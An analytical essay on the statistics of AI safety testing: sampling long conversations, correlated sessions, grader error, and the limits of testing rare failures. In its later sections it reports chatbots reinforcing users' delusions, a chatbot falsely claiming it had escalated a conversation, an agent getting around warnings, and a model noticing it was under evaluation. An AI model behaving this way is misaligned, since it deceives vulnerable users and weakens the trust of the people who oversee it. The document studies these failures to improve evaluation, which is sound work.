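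The hazard can fall even if people aren't getting used to the product, because vulnerable users tend to be harmed early and are then no longer counted in the group at risk. Suppose 10% of users are vulnerable and have a 50% chance of harm in each month, while the rest have none. The hazard for the whole group is 5% in the first month, 2.6% in the second and 1.4% in the third, although nobody's own risk has changed. The FDA calls this "depletion of susceptibles". Testing a new model only on people who have used earlier versions for years therefore calls for caution, since those harmed by the earlier versions may no longer be among them.

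### Sampling long conversations on purpose

When a failure depends on the length of a conversation, evaluators of AI models have an advantage over drug researchers because they can choose which conversations to examine. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations passes turn 300, and a particular failure occurs in 1% of those. The failure rate across all conversations is then 1 in 100,000, so an evaluator who samples at random needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

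An evaluator who samples only conversations that pass turn 300 needs about 300 of them. The random sample of 300,000 would also have contained about 300 long conversations, but the other 299,700 could not have shown the failure. If those shorter conversations average ten turns, reading them would add about 3 million turns to the roughly 90,000 in the long ones.

Sampling separately from groups such as short and long conversations is called stratified sampling. The overall failure rate is the sum of each group's rate multiplied by its share of real use. If 1 in 1,000 conversations passes turn 300, and a test of 300 such long conversations finds no failures, the upper limit on their failure rate is 1%, so failures in them affect at most 1 in 100,000 conversations overall. Short conversations need a separate test. If 3,000 of them show no failures, their limit is 1 in 1,000, which accounts for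 most of the overall limit. The calculation also needs accurate data on real use. If 1 in 100 conversations passes turn 300, rather than 1 in 1,000, the same 1% failure rate does ten times as much harm.

Evaluators usually won't know at which turn the danger starts, so a low cutoff is a sensible choice. Suppose the danger starts at turn 300, but they sample from all conversations that pass turn 100, and one in ten of those also passes turn 300. They would need about 3,000 conversations, which is ten times as many as with a cutoff of 300 but still a hundredth of the random sample.

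The FDA's guidance for reviewers describes an analogous drug case. An analyst combined several studies and got a reassuringly low estimate of phototoxicity, a skin reaction that requires sunlight. A later look at the individual studies showed a substantial rate in the only outpatient study, whose participants were the only ones who had a chance to go out in the sun.

### Many sessions from the same people

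A sample of long conversations may come from a small number of heavy users, and conversations with the same person tend to be alike. If a user's delusions cause a model to respond unsafely on Monday, they may do so again on Tuesday, so the second conversation adds less information than one with a new user.

A standard correction is the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of sessions per user and *r* is the correlation between sessions from the same user. The correlation is 0 if those sessions are no more alike than sessions from different users, and 1 if they all turn out the same way. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative. With 10,000 sessions from 100 users and *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the sessions are about as informative as 920 independent ones.

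| Users | Sessions each | Total sessions | Equivalent independent sessions (*r* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 920 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,260 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Collecting ten times as many sessions from the same 100 people adds almost no information, because sessions from the same person are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.1, or 1,000, however long the study runs. If none of the first 10,000 sessions fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.33%, whereas applying the rule of three as if the sessions were independent would give 0.03%.

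The design effect comes from the variance of an average, so it is only an approximation when nobody has seen a failure. Evaluators also can't measure *r* for a failure that has never happened, but they could estimate it from a milder problem that does occur, or report the result for several values of *r*. In the extreme case, where a failure happens only to 1 user in 200, a study of 100 users has about a 39% chance of including such a person, and extra sessions with the others won't reveal the failure.

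Simulated conversations have the same problem when they share a scenario. Anthropic's influence-campaign tests used 160 conversations, ten for each scenario. If the correlation within a scenario is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 84 independent conversations. If it is 0.5, they provide as much as about 29. Writing more scenarios would then add more information than running each one more often.

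### Harms that also happen without the model

Looking for a first case works when only the model could have caused the failure. For example, one transcript of a model encouraging a user to stop eating is enough to prove that this can happen. But a psychiatric emergency in a user may have another cause, since people who have never used a chatbot have them too.

The FDA gives its reviewers a similar contrast between rare and more common events. Aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, affects perhaps one person in a million each year, so even one case in a drug trial suggests that the drug caused it. Heart attacks and strokes may affect 0.1% to 1% of a trial's population even without the drug, so one or two cases are very hard to interpret without a large controlled trial. FDA statisticians also say in their slides that long follow-up without a control group is useful for detecting events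 not expected to occur naturally.

For a harm with a background rate, an evaluator needs a comparison group and enough people to tell a real increase from chance. If *p*₁ is the rate in the comparison group and *p*₂ is the rate among users, the number of people required in each group is approximately:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the increase (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no increase. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

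Duijnhoven and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In the combined trials they cite, about 36 in 10,000 patients in the control groups had heart attacks, and the drug raised the odds by an estimated 43%, to about 51 in 10,000. With 1,500 patients in each group, researchers would expect about five heart attacks without the drug and eight with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Duijnhoven and colleagues estimate that a trial would need 60,000 patients, 30,000 in each group. Researchers would then expect roughly 108 heart attacks without the drug and 154 with it.

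Their paper also tabulates the numbers for other cases. If the background rate is 1 in 1,000 and a drug doubles it, adding one case per 1,000 people, a trial needs 23,511 people in each group, or about 47,000 in total. If the same harm never occurred without the drug, 3,000 people would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The background rate therefore makes the study about sixteen times larger, even though the larger study has only an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a tenfold increase over the same background rate takes far fewer people, 1,059 in each group.

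A higher background rate can also make a harm easier to detect, if the product multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor. The FDA's reviewer guidance gives the example of a drug that triples nausea in both sexes, from 1% to 3% in men and from 3% to 9% in women. By the formula above, a study would need about 770 people in each group if it enrolled men, but only about 240 if it enrolled women. Similarly, an evaluator might learn more about crises by studying people already prone to them than by studying a much larger general sample. Such a study would need close supervision, and its results would not give the rate for other users.

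Choosing the comparison group is also difficult. If lonely people are more likely to use a companion chatbot every night, users will be lonelier than non-users even if the chatbot has no effect on them. Randomly assigning people to use it or not avoids this bias, which a larger sample would not remove.

### When the grader makes mistakes

At large scale, the grader that decides which conversations contain a failure is usually another AI model, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. If the failure occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a million conversations contain ten failures. The grader flags nine of them, along with about 1,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags is correct.

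Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't solve this. Suppose the developer checks the grader on 100,000 conversations known to be harmless, and it flags 100 of them. The actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08% to 0.12%. That uncertainty, 0.02 percentage points either way, is twenty times the failure rate the developer wants to measure, so people will have to read the flagged conversations. Reading 1,000 of them is feasible, though some may be hundreds of turns long.

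Stratified sampling helps here as well. In the earlier example, 300 conversations past turn 300 contain three failures on average. The same grader would flag an average of 2.7 of those failures and 0.3 harmless conversations, so about 90% of its flags would be correct.

Missed failures are harder to notice, because nobody reads the conversations that the grader passes. If a grader catches a share *s* of failures and flags nothing in *n* sessions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(*ns*). A grader that catches 60% of failures therefore gives a limit two thirds higher than a perfect grader would. To estimate *s*, evaluators need examples of the failure, which are scarce when the failure is rare. They may have to write some themselves and check how many the grader catches.

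The count also depends on how a failure is defined. The FDA warns that splitting one problem into several categories can hide it in drug trials. For example, if swelling of the feet and swelling of the whole body are recorded separately, reviewers may not notice that patients are retaining fluid. Merging categories can also hide a serious problem inside a mild one, such as when a dangerously enlarged colon is recorded as constipation. An AI grader that files a conversation about a suicide plan under "emotional topics" would hide a serious problem in the same way.

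To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1% of long conversations, an evaluator needs 300 conversations if they are all independent and the grader is perfect. With ten conversations from each user and *r* = 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1.9, to 570. If the grader also catches only 80% of failures, the evaluator needs about 710 conversations from 71 users.

### The ceiling on what testing can prove

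Engineers ran into the limits of this arithmetic in the early 1990s, when they had to show that software for aircraft and nuclear plants was safe. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

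Their calculation uses the same formula as the rule of three and assumes that every input is equally likely to cause a failure. They note that testing is even harder if the risk changes during a mission, because testers have to put the system into the state it would have reached at each point and test it there. For a chatbot, that would mean separate tests at turn 1, turn 100 and turn 300.

Another approach Butler and Finelli examined was to find and fix faults, then project the improvement forward. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. AI developers face a similar problem when they retrain a model after a failure, because the clean sessions they have already collected came from the old model.

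The other was to run several independently written versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion. But programmers make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program, in which versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it. A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the failure rate of the filter that checks its replies also assumes independence, but a long, confusing conversation might cause both to fail.

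Littlewood and Strigini examined the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), says that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, supports stronger claims, but these can still fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. It also corrects readers who thought the 1993 paper had set a fixed limit on what a developer can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

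The highest acceptable failure rate for an AI model depends on how widely people use it. If a product handles 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs in one in a million conversations happens 100 times a day. Ruling out that rate directly takes 3 million independent conversations without a failure. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion, unless the developer extrapolates beyond the sample.

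Computers can run such conversations much faster than people have them. Butler and Finelli found that this greatly shortens testing for systems that receive inputs slowly. At a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure was over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that handles one a month. They added that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that once simulated tests are easy to run, confidence depends more on whether the simulation and the judge of its results are trustworthy.

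Faster computers don't shorten a study of people, which has to last as long as the harm takes to develop.

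## Comparing the length of real use with the length of tests

Evaluators who write their own prompts mostly test first replies, so they see almost nothing of long sessions. Evaluators who sample real traffic may see many long sessions, depending on whether they randomly sample turns, conversations or people. The complaint that safety tests leave out long sessions and heavy users is therefore fair to only some evaluations.

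### How long coding agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in each turn. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, at least 60 times the median. These figures measure how long the agent ran, whereas the time horizons published by the evaluator METR measure how long a task would take a skilled person.

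The longest turns nearly doubled in length, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds and almost every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. An evaluator who tracked only typical use would have seen no reason to change the tests.

Those turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions, and people back from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Usage figures depend on who is using the product at the time, so evaluators have to keep updating them.

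Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes to more than 100. Users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which adds up to 520 hours in six months. Under ICH E1, 300 to 600 patients should be treated with a drug for that same period. A minority of users who keep the agent running all day could account for most of the total hours.

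A small test can easily miss the longest turns. If turns above the 99.9th percentile were spread evenly, about one four-turn session in 250 would contain one, and a random sample of 100 sessions would have a 33% chance of including at least one such turn. But they probably cluster among certain users. When Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, experts' prompts led to about 12 actions each and novices' prompts to about five.

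Both sets of figures may understate how long agents work, because they cover only interactive sessions and Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before release, the new model took 30 hours, or 40 times as long as a 45-minute turn, to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (rewrite it so that a computer can check every step).

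Experience also changes how people supervise the agent. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to check less in advance and step in more while the agent is working. If a simulated user approves every command, the test doesn't cover the way many heavy users run the agent.

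### A million words in a month

The transcripts of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT contain over a million words from nearly a month of use, more than the seven Harry Potter books combined. In May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that the world's fate was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet's security, and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

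That is roughly 35,000 words a day. A million English words come to about 1.3 million tokens, so a test that filled the one-million-token context window of several current Claude models would cover only about three quarters of the transcripts.

A short test could have found some of what went wrong. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it told him that it had escalated the conversation for internal review, and later that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Adler recommends regularly testing whether a chatbot is honest about its own features, and a tester can do this in the first message by asking the model to report the conversation.

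One case can't show how common such heavy use is. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them used it as heavily as Brooks did, there would be more than 10,000 such users, but a random sample of 1,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including one. A developer could find them much faster by ranking accounts by total use.

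### How long the tests are

Ibrahim and colleagues base their claim about test length on two reviews from 2023 and 2024, which found that most safety evaluations grade individual replies to prompts chosen by researchers. That evidence is dated because it predates the 2026 system cards, which regularly include tests with several turns.

In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published a test of 77 model variants from eight developers, using simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The test had over 50,000 conversations and over a million messages, so the average conversation had about 20 messages, or ten turns. That is more than twice as many turns as in a typical Claude Code session, although people use coding agents and chatbots differently. If the messages averaged 150 words, the average conversation would contain about 3,000 words, and the Brooks transcripts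 would be over 300 times as long.

Ten turns were enough to reveal a serious problem in older models. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when Brooks had his conversations. These figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in real use, because Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult cases. It also had to test the older models through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs) rather than in the apps that consumers had used.

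A ten-turn test before release would probably have shown that GPT-4o tended to feed delusions, but not what effects a month of this could have. Longer tests matter more for a model with a 2% failure rate, because some of the conversations it passed may have ended too early to show a failure.

Transluce's conversations also came from only 157 simulated users. Each model variant had about 650 conversations on average, or roughly four per simulated user, so the conversations were not independent.

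### What developers report about long sessions

For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new threats and tactics. It also found that the model tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models did, which a one-turn test could not have shown. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added a set of multi-turn tests on election integrity. These changes cover more subjects and tactics but don't necessarily make the test conversations longer.

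OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) deals with long conversations more directly. It includes conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which an adversarial simulated user reacts to the model's replies. OpenAI calls these "extended conversations" and says they can help identify problems that emerge only over long exchanges. But its description doesn't give the number of turns, so readers can't compare their length with that of real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the same kind of test for a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

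OpenAI grades every reply and reports the share that comply with its policies, which makes late failures hard to see. In a conversation with 40 replies, a model that gives two unsafe ones scores 95% whether they come near the start or at the end. A breakdown by turn number would show the difference.

OpenAI has also tested use that continues across conversations. According to a summary of OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), better use of earlier context improved safety results on suicide and self-harm by up to 50% in long single conversations. In tests spanning several conversations, results for GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% to 52%.

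The Astra card has an appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. Dots can handle recurring work and follow up by email or text message. To study the effect of persistence, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated time budgets of up to a year, along with a clock and a way to wait. In one test, the model tried to get around a warning in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute budget and 15.0% with a one-year budget.

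The model had a year available but did not work for a year. OpenAI notes that the model spent less simulated time on tasks in that setting, so the rate may be lower because the model did less rather than because it behaved better. The result therefore does not show that a year of work makes no difference.

In another test, dots did a series of tasks in the same environment. Moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten in between. No run had a severe breach. The total number of tasks rose from seven to twelve, so if each task carried the same risk, the rate should have risen to about 14%. The risk per task may therefore grow as the series gets longer, but the difference could also be chance if OpenAI did few runs. A related test of changing permissions had only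 49 runs. Even if the risk per task is constant, a seven-task test understates the chance that a user who keeps a dot running for months will see a violation.

OpenAI also sent dots a stream of 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs. Of the 50,000 emails, 16,600 were attacks, and none succeeded. If the attacks were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their success rate at about 0.02%. But emails in the same run share a history and may share other features, so it is safer to count the 100 runs. That puts the upper limit on the share of such runs that would include a successful attack at about 3%.

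Outside testers may have very little time. Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra for strategic deception and sabotage. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing period was short and the model often mentioned that it was being evaluated.

### How the sampling unit changes the answer

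Suppose a developer's logs contain 1,000 conversations, of which 999 have two turns each and one has 1,000 turns. The long conversation contains 1,000 of the 2,998 turns, so an evaluator who picks a turn at random has about a one-in-three chance of landing in it, compared with one in 1,000 if they pick a conversation at random.

| Evaluator picks at random | Chance of picking from the long conversation |
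|---|---|
| A conversation | 0.1% |
| A user, if 500 people had these conversations | 0.2% |
| A turn | 33% |

Picking turns favours long conversations in proportion to their length, which statisticians call length-biased sampling. The average conversation in this example has three turns. But if an evaluator picks a turn at random and checks the length of the conversation it came from, the average is:

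(999 × 2² + 1 × 1,000²) / 2,998 ≈ 335 turns

About 23% of all turns in the logs come after turn 300 of the long conversation, so an evaluator who grades a random sample of turns will see many late replies.

Anthropic used different units of analysis in its two studies. For part of the February study, it sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its API, a method it warns overrepresents work with many calls in a row. For the June study, it analysed whole sessions, which typically had about four turns. Both approaches are valid, but for different questions. An evaluator should sample turns to find out how often a model's replies are unsafe, conversations to find out what share of them go wrong, and people to find out how many are affected.

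Sampling turns can also make evaluators overconfident, because the late turns may come from very few people. Suppose the logs hold 10,000 conversations with the same mix of lengths, and an evaluator grades 3,000 turns. About 1,000 of those turns will come from ten long conversations, about 100 from each. If turns from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1, those 1,000 turns are only as informative as about 92 independent turns. The figure would be even lower if one heavy user had several of those conversations.

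A product with hundreds of millions of users can avoid most of this problem, because its logs may contain enough long conversations for almost every sampled turn to come from a different person. A small product, a specialised topic or a limited release may have too few long conversations for this.

Looking at one turn from each long conversation also works better for lasting failures than for brief ones. Suppose that 5% of the 1,000-turn conversations go wrong at turn 300. If the model gives one bad reply and then recovers, only about 1 in 60,000 randomly chosen turns will show the failure. If it adopts a harmful persona and keeps it until the end, about 1 in 86 will. An evaluator who reads long conversations in full would find either failure in 1 of every 20 conversations, but would have to read 20,000 turns to find it.

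Graders also need the conversation before the sampled turn, and may need the later turns too. Without the earlier turns, a reply from turn 300 may look harmless even if it encourages a delusion that the user described at turn 40. Anthropic can see the history behind an individual tool call, but it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session, so it can't follow an agent's actions over time.

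The same question about sampling applies to replays. To compare Astra with an earlier model, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and generated a new final turn for each. Each task therefore counts once, whether it has two turns or 500, so the share of long tasks in the sample depends on how many there are rather than how many turns they contain.

A random sample of conversations can overrepresent heavy users even when the sample includes few long sessions. If 99 people each have one short conversation in a month and one person has 100, that person is 1% of users but has just over half of the conversations. A failure that affects only that person could look widespread in a random sample of conversations but would probably not appear in a random sample of people.

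### Which evaluations leave out long use

The table applies this to the main kinds of evaluation. It assumes that long sessions and heavy users are both uncommon.

| Evaluation | Long sessions | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompts, one reply each | None | None, since each test starts from nothing |
| Simulated conversations of about ten turns | Covers ordinary lengths but not extreme ones | Usually none, unless the test includes earlier sessions |
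| Random conversations from real traffic | Few | Many, compared with their share of users |
| Random turns from real traffic | Many | Many, but possibly the same few people |
| Random users | Few | Few |

The complaint about undersampling applies best to sets of written prompts. It also applies to simulated conversations if a developer uses ten-turn conversations to support a claim about sessions of several hundred turns. It is mostly wrong about random samples of turns, where evaluators should worry more about how many different people the turns came from.

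Stress tests need a different standard. OpenAI builds one set of tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Making the mix of lengths more realistic would not help much, because most real conversations are easy. It would help more to add difficult cases that arise late in a conversation, such as a user who has spent 300 turns developing a delusion and now asks the model to help him act on it.

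Samples of real traffic are also limited before a release because all the recorded conversations involve earlier models. The user's message at turn 300 responds to what the old model said at turn 299, and the conversation might have gone differently by then with a new model.

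## How chatbot behaviour changes as a conversation grows

In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A spokesperson repeated the point the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide brought the lawsuit.

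The post gives no failure rates and doesn't specify how many messages make a conversation long. It also leaves open whether the risk per reply changes as the conversation grows. A planner most needs to know this, because short tests are enough if the risk stays constant.

### What people's chat logs can show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations contained most of the messages. A Gemini model labelled every message for 28 behaviours, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters in 77.9% of the cases they checked.

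When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. When the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

These figures can't establish causation. The same correlation would appear if romantic replies kept people talking, if long conversations made the chatbot more romantic, or if lonely people who had fallen in love with a chatbot wrote romantic messages and stayed up all night talking to it, whatever it replied. The calculation also counts messages rather than conversations, so the longest conversations dominate the result. Everyone in the study had reported harm, so there is no comparison with people who had long conversations and were not harmed.

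### Adding earlier messages to the same conversation

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real transcripts to test models, holding the user's latest message fixed and changing only how much of the earlier conversation the model received. It drew on 589 conversation histories from 18 users. Each history is a window of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, showed at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

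For every user message in a window, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers discarded each reply after GPT-5.1 judged it, so the next test continued from the original transcript. In earlier checks, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of human raters 79.8% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

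Models differed widely even without extra context. Delusional behaviour, which includes claiming sentience and endorsing a user's false beliefs, appeared in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies, 50.3% of GPT-4o's and about 70% of Grok 4.20's. The rate in the original transcripts was 86.2%, largely because the researchers had picked windows where the chatbot behaved badly.

They then gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 more messages from immediately before each window. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The table shows the average effect of 100 extra messages on each group of behaviours.

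| Behaviour of GPT-5.4 | Rate without extra messages | Change per 100 extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship, such as expressing love for the user | 11.1% | about +6 points |
| Delusional | 15.6% | about +4 points |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | 63.2% | about −4 points |
| Sycophancy, such as flattering the user | about 21% | no clear effect |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | under 1% | no clear effect |

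This design avoids part of the problem with the chat logs, where troubled users may well talk for longer. Here, the same person sends the same message whether the model receives ten earlier messages or 360.

The extra messages still add content as well as length, and much of that content is GPT-4o encouraging delusions. Moore and colleagues partly adjusted for this by including how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, and the effects in the table remained. But that adjustment can't account for everything in 350 messages, such as a pet name or a shared mythology. An evaluator could isolate the effect of length by instead adding 350 messages on an unrelated subject, such as cooking. The distinction may not matter much for a release decision, because length and content build up together in real users' conversations.

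The self-harm result is less certain than it looks because its 350 replies come from 40 windows and only six people. If replies to the same person have a correlation of 0.1, those 350 are about as informative as 50 independent ones. An 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference between two separate groups would require about 290 independent replies in each. Testing the same windows with and without extra context is more sensitive, but this wasn't a clean comparison of the same windows, because the 30.0% baseline used all 40 and only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages could supply the longer context.

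The longer history may also have affected the judge, GPT-5.1, which received it too. Its accuracy had been checked with only three earlier messages. The results for delusional and relationship behaviour have the same weakness, though they rest on more windows (188 and 145).

The two rows with no clear effect differ in how strongly they count against a large one. The sycophancy result comes from 235 windows and a behaviour that was already common, so a large effect would probably have shown up. GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in only about two of some 480 replies, so extra context could have doubled that rate without the change being detectable.

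Even the longest of these tests is much shorter than the heaviest use. A window with 400 extra messages contains roughly 60,000 words, while Allan Brooks's transcripts ran to over a million.

### Some models get safer

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that the same conversation history can make one model more dangerous and another safer. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. As they talked, Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot took on a name and claimed to be conscious.

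The team then sent 12 test messages to five models. In one message, Lee proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Each model received every message once with no history, once after the first 50 turns, and once after all 116. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast started at 1.65 and didn't change significantly. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did more to protect Lee when there was more history, by challenging his beliefs, showing concern or directing him to other people for help.

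On first messages alone, GPT-4o appeared less than half as risky as Grok. With the full conversation history, its risk score was higher than Grok's average for the whole study. A one-turn test would therefore have understated GPT-4o's risk in particular, and slightly overstated that of the two safest models.

The study used one invented conversation and, with few exceptions, one reply per test. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they did know how much history the model had received. The results for OpenAI's newer models also differ from DelusionEval's. GPT-5.2 improved with more context in this study, while GPT-5.4 got worse in DelusionEval. These results may not conflict, because the models and the scoring were different. The difference may also arise because Lee's illness becomes obvious by turn 116, whereas many of the real conversations in DelusionEval involved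 romance or vague mysticism. A longer history contains more evidence that something is wrong, but also more bad replies for the model to continue. Which of these matters more seems to depend on the model and on how plain the evidence is.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. In the messages, an imaginary user moved gradually from mild odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Four trained raters judged when each model first treated the experiences as a possible clinical problem.

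| First clinical framing | Models |
|---|---|
| Days 3 to 7 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Instant |
| Day 14 | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
| Days 21 to 26 | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Never | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Among the last ten models, a test that stopped after 20 messages would not have distinguished the six that later changed course from the four that never did. The user's symptoms worsened as the conversation grew, so the study can't separate the effect of conversation length from that of symptom severity. The study also tested each model in only one conversation.

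Recognition didn't always lead to protective advice. Both GPT-5.1 models eventually settled on a clinical view, but neither advised the user to spend less time with the chatbot. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help on day 3 and never again, which resembles the breakdown OpenAI had described.

### Why replies change

One explanation is that models follow early instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on simulated 50-turn conversations. In the simplest version, the user gave one instruction at the start, such as to make every reply snarky, and then asked ordinary questions. Accuracy in following the instruction fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last, and by more than 11% for the best model. When users gradually added instructions, up to three, the average fall was 63%.

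When the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. The age of the instruction therefore seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. Length also had some effect, since accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start of the conversation.

The usual hypothesis concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it writes the next word. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues saw instructions weaken within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that a fixed instruction gets a shrinking share of attention as other text accumulates. *DIAL* (2026) offers some indirect support. Its method adjusts the model's internal calculations at every word rather than relying on an instruction in the first message, and it kept more of the requested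 content in the replies over ten turns.

This could explain why a model stops following a safety rule in its system prompt, but it is a weaker explanation for why trained behaviour would degrade, because the model's weights don't change during a conversation.

A second line of research looks at the helpful assistant persona that developers train a model to adopt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of three open models that tracks how closely they keep to this persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to it when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Drift was moderately correlated (0.39 to 0.52) with more harmful replies to a later request.

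However, the drift depended mostly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. A short test that included an emotional disclosure, or a demand that the model describe its inner life, might therefore reveal much of the same behaviour. But people may only write such messages after a long build-up, so testers would have to know what to write.

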